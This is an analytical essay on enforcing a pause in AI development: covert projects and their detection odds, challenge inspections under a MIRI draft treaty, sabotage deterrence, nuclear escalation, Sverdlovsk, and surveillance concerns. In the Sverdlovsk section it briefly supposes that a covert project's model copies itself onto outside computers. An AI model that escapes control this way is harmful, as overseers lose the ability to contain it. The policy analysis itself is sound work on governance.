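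Plan A also nearly halts declared AI, holding it at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s until about 2040. A covert project could catch up with declared AI during those years. But unlike under a halt that began today, the defenders would have vast numbers of expert-level AI systems to help them search for the project and prepare for an attack.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think the comparison obviously favours either plan. Much depends on what happens to chips. Another participant suggested that a full halt should shrink chip production and forbid research on more efficient chips. Otherwise, decades of hardware progress would let anyone who broke the agreement develop AI much faster.

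### A supervised shadow project

After many years of a full halt, governments might have little idea what a covert project could achieve. MIRI discusses one possible remedy, in which the international authority would run its own closely supervised project, with only as many chips as it expected a cheat to have, to see how far it got.

Governments could use the test's results to judge how urgently to search and whether the permitted amount of computing was still safe. The test would resemble penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its own systems. It would be needed more as a halt got longer, because small differences in the assumed rate of progress compound. After ten years, algorithms would be about six times as efficient if they improved 1.2-fold a year, but 58 times as efficient if they improved 1.5-fold.

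The main objection is that a successful shadow project would build what the agreement exists to prevent. MIRI's researcher says the idea sometimes looks like risking disaster to keep track of a covert project that may not exist. If international supervision made it safe to develop superintelligence, governments could supervise everyone's work and wouldn't need a halt. The project would also produce new algorithms and train people to use them, and a spy or a departing employee could take the algorithms and the expertise to a real covert project. A member government might also suspect that the shadow project was a cover for its rivals to get ahead.

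The test might not answer the question very well either. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 chips would escape monitoring, and a test with 50,000 would be weak evidence of how far a cheat with ten times as many could get. One team's failure also wouldn't prove that another team would fail.

Researchers could avoid some of the danger by stopping well below the forbidden level. They could train small models with each year's best methods, measure how much less computing the new methods needed, and estimate what a larger project could do with them. Such a test would miss improvements that help only at large scale, so researchers might underestimate how fast a covert project was moving. MIRI's researcher takes no firm position on shadow projects and would leave the decision to the agreement's negotiators.

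## What happens after a violation is suspected

Finding a covert project doesn't by itself stop it. Someone first has to notice something odd, such as a warehouse that draws 10 megawatts all night. An intelligence agency then has to work out what the building is, and it may never do so. If it does, its government needs proof that it can show to other countries, which it may not have even when it knows the truth. Countries that accept the proof still have to agree on a response, and they may do nothing.

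The chance of failure compounds across these gaps. If enforcers have an 80% chance of getting from each stage to the next, a suspicion leads to action only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a 20% chance of punishment is enough to deter a state, inspectors would then need about a 39% chance of noticing something suspicious (0.2 ÷ 0.51).

### Why the evidence may stay unclear

At an undeclared site, enforcers only have to prove that the chips are there. But they may have to go inside to do that, and until then the owner can claim the site is a cryptocurrency mine.

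Declared sites are harder to judge because, as Daley points out, one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who check it for forbidden training could also learn how quickly a rival can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

A state obeying the agreement may still want to keep inspectors out. Suppose one in ten suspicious military sites hides a violation, guilty states always refuse an inspection, and innocent states refuse 30% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation from 10% to only 27%, because most refusals come from innocent states.

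Governments may also be unwilling to share evidence that came from a spy or an intercepted message, because showing it to other countries could expose the source. Scher and colleagues want the agreement's technical body to be secure enough for intelligence services to trust it. But their draft also requires that body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. Taken literally, this means an American tip about a hidden Chinese site would reach the Chinese government, along with any clues to the tip's source.

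States that share the same evidence can still disagree about how much proof is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than figures from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. For AI, Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel should test claims about how easily a state could cheat, and should publish its conclusions without revealing the methods.

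### The steps in the MIRI draft

The draft sets out four main responses to a suspected violation. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and both have to agree to any decision.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the suspected country to explain | Any member | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council | Access within 24 hours of the decision |
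| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | Executive Council | None |
| Protective Actions, including sabotage and military strikes | Any member, with a review by the Executive Council | None |

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. While inspectors wait for access, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the requesting country and the suspected country must approve the inspectors.

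Asking for an explanation before requesting an inspection warns the suspect. Over the five days allowed for a reply and the one day for access, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the draft's limit on a training run. The draft doesn't require consultation before an inspection request, so a country that fears losing evidence could request one immediately.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the Council agrees to change the limit. That is high by the standards of 1963, but too few to cover every site in some distributed projects. Rahman's cheapest network for a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP, for example, had 34 sites.

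A more serious weakness is that the United States and China can each veto an inspection on their own territory and a finding that they broke the agreement. A veto would look suspicious but wouldn't prove a violation. The procedure could work as written against a smaller country, but a dispute between the two could go straight from an unsatisfactory explanation to action by one of them, because any member may take Protective Actions without the Council's approval.

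Except in emergencies, members should try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. A country that uses force must keep it proportionate, limit harm to civilians, and publicly state what it is attacking and when it will stop. It may not use the threat of superintelligence as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.

The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for force, but it doesn't define either term or specify how strong the evidence must be. The two need different standards. A mistaken inspection would waste a few days and cause some embarrassment, so even a 10% chance of a violation might justify one, but a mistaken air strike could start a war.

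### The inspection that no country has used

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member can request one, and the accused country can't simply refuse (The National, 2026), but no country has ever used the procedure. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never requested an inspection. In April 2018 an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead.

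A current dispute over Sudan shows how a case can stall after one government concludes that a violation occurred but before others accept the proof. In April 2025 the US government announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. According to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, Sudan denied it and complained that Washington had bypassed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to which both countries belong. Journalists later published images of chlorine containers near small craters. Human Rights Watch (2025) confirmed where the videos were filmed, called for a challenge inspection, and asked the United States to publish the evidence behind its sanctions.

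*U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that a Sudanese government committee announced in July 2026 that it had found no evidence of chemical weapons use. The American ambassador replied that a domestic inquiry was no substitute for independent verification. Sudan says it invited American experts to investigate and got no answer. In September the OPCW said it was still seeking clarification from Sudan. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the OPCW's Executive Council was still examining the allegations at the end of November, 19 months after the American announcement. Sudan has a seat on that council until May 2027.

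Countries avoid challenge inspections for several likely reasons. The accuser has to submit supporting information, which may reveal how it spies. If inspectors arrive after the evidence has gone, the accused country can claim that they found it innocent. It can also ask for inspections of the accuser's own secret sites in return. Sanctions are simpler, because a government can impose them without proving its case to anyone else. A first request would also seem more drastic the longer the procedure goes unused.

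All of these reasons would apply to AI. Governments might still be more willing to request an inspection, because a hidden superintelligence project would threaten them directly, while chlorine in Sudan doesn't threaten the United States. An AI agreement could also make inspections routine from the start, so that requesting one would not amount to an accusation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage its project before it gained that control. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. If every state expects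 this, each has little reason to seek sole control.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred attacks during the Cold War. MAIM instead relies on disabling a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium on AI would be unenforceable without the threat of force. The MIRI draft would in effect put such a threat into a treaty.

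The threat works only if rivals can see the activity they are supposed to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, says deterrence needs a red line that states can monitor, and that states must be able and willing to act when someone crosses it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line and that AI development has no equivalent.

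Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes two ways a country could misjudge a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and attack. Or it might count chips carefully but miss a new algorithm that made them far more useful. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the company wasn't hiding its work. Arnold also worries that progress could be too fast for spies to follow, and that each side might strike early because it expected the other to do so.

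Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals, for example, have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

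Hendrycks and Khoja's reply fits an open race better than a covert project. They assume that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, but a project under a pause could use smaller sites. Months may also be too little time to confirm a suspected site, because the CIA took three years to become confident about Fordow. Daley warns that a state that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied has found out too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. Bombing the data centre at that point would destroy the chips but not every copy of the weights.

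A pause solves part of the red-line problem. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster would itself be a violation, so a rival wouldn't have to judge how close a project was to superintelligence. This makes mistakes about what counts as a violation less likely, but it doesn't help anyone find the cluster.

Sabotage may also be too mild a punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja cite an objection by RAND researchers that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. A state that expects nothing worse might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still help, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. A state with a covert project would already be spending on secrecy to protect it, and the state's intentions would be revealed only once someone found the project.

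### A violator with nuclear weapons

Scher and colleagues cite several attacks as precedents for Protective Actions, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, the states best able to run a large covert AI project, both have them.

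A simple calculation shows what a leader would have to believe to attack one of them. Suppose that nuclear war and an AI catastrophe would be equally bad. Let q be the chance that the suspicion is correct, f the chance that a real covert project would end in catastrophe if left alone, k the chance that a strike would stop it, and w the chance that the strike would lead to nuclear war. The strike reduces the total risk only if

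q × f × k > w

The table gives the highest risk of nuclear war that a leader could accept if a strike had a 50% chance of stopping the project.

| Chance that the suspicion is correct | f = 1% | f = 10% | f = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 4.5% | 36% |

A leader who thinks a covert project has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe could hardly ever justify bombing a nuclear power, even with excellent evidence, while a leader who thinks the chance is 80% might do it on weak evidence. In this table, better intelligence triples the acceptable risk, and raising the estimated chance of catastrophe from 1% to 80% multiplies it by 80.

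MIRI expects leaders to hold beliefs like those in the last column. Scher and colleagues write that once leaders understand the threat, they will probably be willing to use limited military force against it. Leaders who saw superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival would destroy a rival's data centres even if the rival might retaliate. Because the rival would know this, those leaders would rarely have to strike.

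This answer is consistent, but it implies that the same leaders would accept a 12% risk of nuclear war over a suspicion that was probably wrong. The violator also has to believe the threat, but it presumably thinks its project is safe and may doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war to stop it. The draft asks members not to retaliate against justified Protective Actions, but a state that had already broken the agreement might retaliate anyway.

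Critics reply that verification can't make states willing to enforce an agreement. Friedman argues that monitoring can show that a state broke a rule but can't give either side a reason to keep to the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Daley similarly writes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also leaves open whether leaders would order aggressive sabotage, and warns that governments may be too slow to develop the means to carry it out.

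Plan A proposes putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each side could more easily punish a violation by destroying the other's data centres. Friedman objects that such exposed sites could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. The threat would also cover only the computing a state had declared, since the state would keep the chips for a covert project at home.

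Less dangerous responses include sanctions, a chip embargo and covert cyberattacks. The other countries could also resume their own AI development, which is the punishment in Gan's model. A nuclear-armed violator would probably find that threat easier to believe than the threat of an air strike, but carrying it out would end the pause.

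## Whether secret work would be more dangerous than the work a pause stops

A covert project that escapes every check counts against a pause only if it is more dangerous than the open work the pause stopped. Critics who make the secrecy argument assume it would be, because hidden work has less oversight. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an early statement of the argument, lists driving research underground as one of three ways a pause could make a catastrophe more likely.

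### What a secret project loses

Oversight comes from several groups of people, and a covert state project would lose some of them but not all.

| Source of oversight | What it contributes | In a covert state project |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety staff | Early and thorough tests | Could stay, but leaders would choose them partly for loyalty |
| Outside testers | Judgement from people with no stake in the launch | Mostly lost, apart from a few with security clearance |
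| Regulators and legislators | Power to stop the work | A few officials at home may know |
| Press | Public pressure | Lost until someone leaks |
| Courts | Power to demand documents and award damages | Mostly lost, because people can't sue over work they don't know about |
| Published research | Errors found by strangers | The project can read other people's work but can't publish its own |

Some safeguards do not require outsiders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage. A covert project could set up such a team, but if the project's leaders ignored a warning, the team could not tell anyone else without exposing the project.

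Legislatures can also oversee secret government work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the rules for special access programmes, which protect the US Defense Department's most sensitive work. The department reports on these programmes to Congress, but the Secretary of Defense can waive part of this duty. The details then go to only four people on each of the defence and intelligence committees: the chair, the ranking member, the staff director and a security manager. Patell and Guest suggest forbidding such waivers for programmes derived from AI.

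These rules would help less with a project that broke a treaty, because briefing a legislator would mean admitting the violation. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* notes that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. The essay defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. It predicts that in a secret project, a few dozen people would have to make the AI trustworthy and judge whether they had succeeded. It recommends instead giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to a company's internal models.

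A covert project couldn't bring in many outsiders without risking exposure. At the illustrative leak rate of 0.1% per person per year, adding 100 outside reviewers to a 50-person project would raise its chance of exposure within two years from 10% to 26%.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

An accident in the Soviet germ-weapons programme shows what secrecy can do when something goes wrong. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of about 1.2 million people. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the day crew had removed two air filters to check them, and the night crew, who didn't get the message, started the dryers. Another filter clogged and burst. The crew noticed at once but needed three hours to shut the process down. At least 80 people fell ill, and at least 68 of them died.

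The plant's commander reported the leak to Moscow, which told him to keep quiet. The military did not tell local health authorities what had escaped, although inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless patients get the right antibiotics. The government blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, the public health researcher Viktor Romanenko knew immediately that the source was airborne. He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat. Secrecy hampered the response but did not prevent it, since health workers handed out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people.

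Secrecy also made it harder to learn from the accident. Fifteen years passed before *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that the death toll is still uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

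The leak resulted from a miscommunication between two shifts, which could also happen at a plant that inspectors visit regularly. The case is therefore better evidence that secrecy worsens the response to an accident than that it makes accidents more likely, though nobody knows how many of the deaths a prompt warning would have prevented.

Staff at a covert AI project would have the same reason to stay silent. If their model copied itself onto outside computers, other countries would need to know what it could do and how to recognise it, but a warning would reveal the violation. Silence could do more harm than it did in Sverdlovsk, because the spores dispersed, but an AI could keep spreading. However, doctors in 1979 had drugs that worked against anthrax, while an early warning about an AI might achieve little if nobody knew how to stop it.

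Sverdlovsk doesn't show that prohibitions create secret projects, because the Soviet programme began long before the ban. Scientific American's reconstruction dates the programme's start to 1928, and *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* gives March 1975 as the date the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The ban did give Moscow another reason to lie about the programme.

### Why a hidden project might be safer

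With fewer chips and people, a covert project would probably progress more slowly than the companies did before they stopped, which would give others more time to find it. But having few chips could make the project less careful, because chips used for safety tests can't be used at the same time to make the model more capable.

If everyone else has stopped, a covert project also has less reason to hurry, unless it suspects that its rivals are cheating too. Fear of discovery pushes the other way. Suppose a team could finish now or spend another year on safety work that would halve the chance of disaster, and that inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the project during that year. Let success be worth 1, disaster −1 and discovery −0.5:

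| Team's estimate of the risk if it finishes now | Average result of finishing now | Average result of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 4% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

A team that thinks the risk is high does better by waiting, so fear of discovery mainly hurries people who already believe their work is safe. A pause may leave a larger share of these people in the field, because those who see more danger are more likely to obey it. If they are wrong about the danger, a covert project could be more reckless than the average company was before the pause.

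### How open is open development?

The secrecy argument compares a covert project with work that outsiders can check, but much of the work in 2026 is hard for them to see. In 2025 the AI Futures Project guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first had it. It expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, competitors and government intervention. Its warning about secrecy concerned a few dozen people at a company that would be breaking no law.

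According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model for fear that people could use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after the company promised more safeguards. Anthropic voluntarily withheld another model, Mythos, from the public. Such decisions control who can use a finished model, but give outsiders little say in how a company trains one or uses it internally.

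Lawful military work is even harder for the public to check. Patell and Guest note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have received US defence awards with a ceiling of $200 million. They also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival may therefore feel threatened by a company's unreleased model even if the government is not involved.

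Companies that operate openly still have more oversight than a covert project would. Their existence is public, their staff can resign and criticise them, and an alarmed government knows where to find them. But the difference is smaller for powerful unreleased models than for products that people can buy and test, and the unreleased models may matter more for the risk of catastrophe.

### Comparing the risks

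The secrecy argument's conclusion depends on how the danger from covert work compares with the danger that the pause removes:

added risk = chance that a project starts × chance that it stays hidden long enough × chance of disaster if it succeeds

A pause lowers total risk if it adds less risk through secret work than it removes by stopping open work. The added risk should include only projects that the pause creates or makes more dangerous.

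The figures below are illustrative. They apply the 20% yearly chance of discovery from the discussion of breakout time to two projects, one that needs ten years and one that needs two.

| | Ten-year project | Two-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it starts | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it stays hidden long enough | 11% | 64% |
| Chance of disaster if it succeeds | 60% | 60% |
| Added risk | 3% | 19% |
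| Risk that the pause removes | 10% | 10% |
| Change in total risk | Falls by 7 points | Rises by 9 points |

The result depends on the chance that a secret project stays hidden long enough to finish, because that is the only input that differs between the two cases. The pause neither raises nor lowers total risk when that chance is 33%, which corresponds to about five years of hidden work at this rate of discovery. If a project needs longer than that, the pause lowers total risk.

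Both examples also make a large concession to the secrecy argument, because they treat successful covert work as six times as dangerous as the open work that stops. If it were only twice as dangerous, with a 20% chance of disaster, the two-year project would add about 6 points of risk and the pause would still remove 10. In general, a pause raises total risk only if

chance that a project starts and stays hidden long enough > risk removed ÷ chance of disaster if it succeeds

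The AI Futures Project estimates about a 10% chance that covert work would succeed undetected before 2040. At that probability, covert work would have to be more than ten times as dangerous as the open work the pause stops for the pause to backfire. But the estimate is specific to Plan A, which has strong verification and a head start on tracking chips.

Some critics doubt that a pause removes much risk. If open work resumed later with a 7% chance of disaster instead of 10%, the pause would remove only 3 percentage points, roughly what the ten-year project adds. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would harm safety research because researchers could test their ideas only on older models. They would, however, have more time to study those models. The case for a temporary pause therefore depends on how people use the time, though a permanent prohibition would not depend on later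 work being safer.

### How the design changes the answer

A ban in one country removes less risk than a treaty would, because it stops only part of the world's open work. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains to readers who want a slowdown for reasons such as job losses why it doesn't work for one country to slow down alone.

An exemption for national security could make a one-country ban worse. Companies would have to stop, but the government could collect their chips and researchers in a classified programme. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that if the United States spent about the same share of its economy as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, using about 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts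 of power. The paper does not predict that this will happen or assume that the project would be secret.

A covert project with 500,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, less than 1% of that run. An exemption could therefore put far more computing into secret work than cheating would. The exempted programme would be lawful and might report to a few legislators, but it would lose most outside testing and press scrutiny.

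The secrecy argument is strongest against a treaty without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections, and Scientific American estimates that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s, more than ten years after the treaty took effect. Western analysts missed the Soviet production of anthrax until they heard about the Sverdlovsk leak. The United States then declined to use the convention's formal complaint procedure.

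If spies and defectors had only a 5% chance of finding a covert AI project each year, a ten-year project would have a 60% chance of finishing undetected. With the other figures from the examples, it would add 18 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the two-year project adds under better inspections.

A verified treaty leaves a covert project with fewer chips and makes it more likely to be discovered. The treaty can still fail if inspectors don't find all the chips, if the research needs few chips, or if governments won't act on the evidence. Scher and colleagues propose reaching full verification in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures, because arms control has usually developed that way. The early stages would share some of the weaknesses of a treaty without inspections and give states more time to hoard chips.

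### What verification misses and what it intrudes on

Better verification makes a covert project less likely to succeed, but critics of Plan A object that it provides a way to count chips without settling how they should be used. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan describes at length how the United States and China would monitor and disable each other's computing but says little about how they would agree on what to forbid. In one scene from the plan, the two presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other over the phone. The essay expresses doubt that governments would put their economies at each other's mercy without better procedures.

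The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better proposal. It argued that transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a starting point, but it doesn't answer the worry that governments would refuse to sign. An unclear rule also makes verification less useful, because inspectors can confirm what a company did but not whether it was allowed.

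The essay's other objection is that Plan A would enable government surveillance. The plan would route almost all AI use through monitored data centres, where governments would have physical access to people's exchanges with AI in readable form. If most business, engineering and politics came to depend on AI, a government could watch nearly everything. The plan includes a privacy protection called zero data retention, under which companies don't store users' questions and answers. But the plan caps computing with full protection at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion for computing with no protection. The essay adds that nothing in the plan would stop governments from dropping the protection while keeping the monitoring.

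Astral Codex Ten defends the plan by comparing its chip rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and people would keep their phones and laptops. Its guess is that the chip industry, now about as heavily regulated as the median American industry, would become more heavily regulated than 95% of American industries. It also notes that some monitoring already happens. OpenAI banned a user over violent posts months before that person killed eight people in Canada, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities.

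The comparison with medicines is convincing for the rules on chips, which affect a small number of large companies. It is much less convincing for monitoring AI use, because registering a factory doesn't reveal what its customers say. OpenAI's decision not to contact the police also shows that a company can now refuse to pass on what it sees, a choice it might lose if officials had direct access.

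The AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives to its plan, except perhaps a full shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI. It added that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private computing and without its ban on new open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the ban is a real loss of freedom. One unpersuaded commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A with the privacy rules when both governments might prefer it without them.

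How much privacy people would lose depends largely on what the agreement forbids. Inspectors could enforce a limit on training runs mostly without reading users' conversations. A ban on research is more intrusive, and Scher weighed the loss of privacy against effectiveness when ranking ways to verify such a ban. A treaty could leave research free and accept that small covert projects would improve their algorithms, or it could restrict research to slow those projects, which would mean monitoring far more people who have done nothing wrong.
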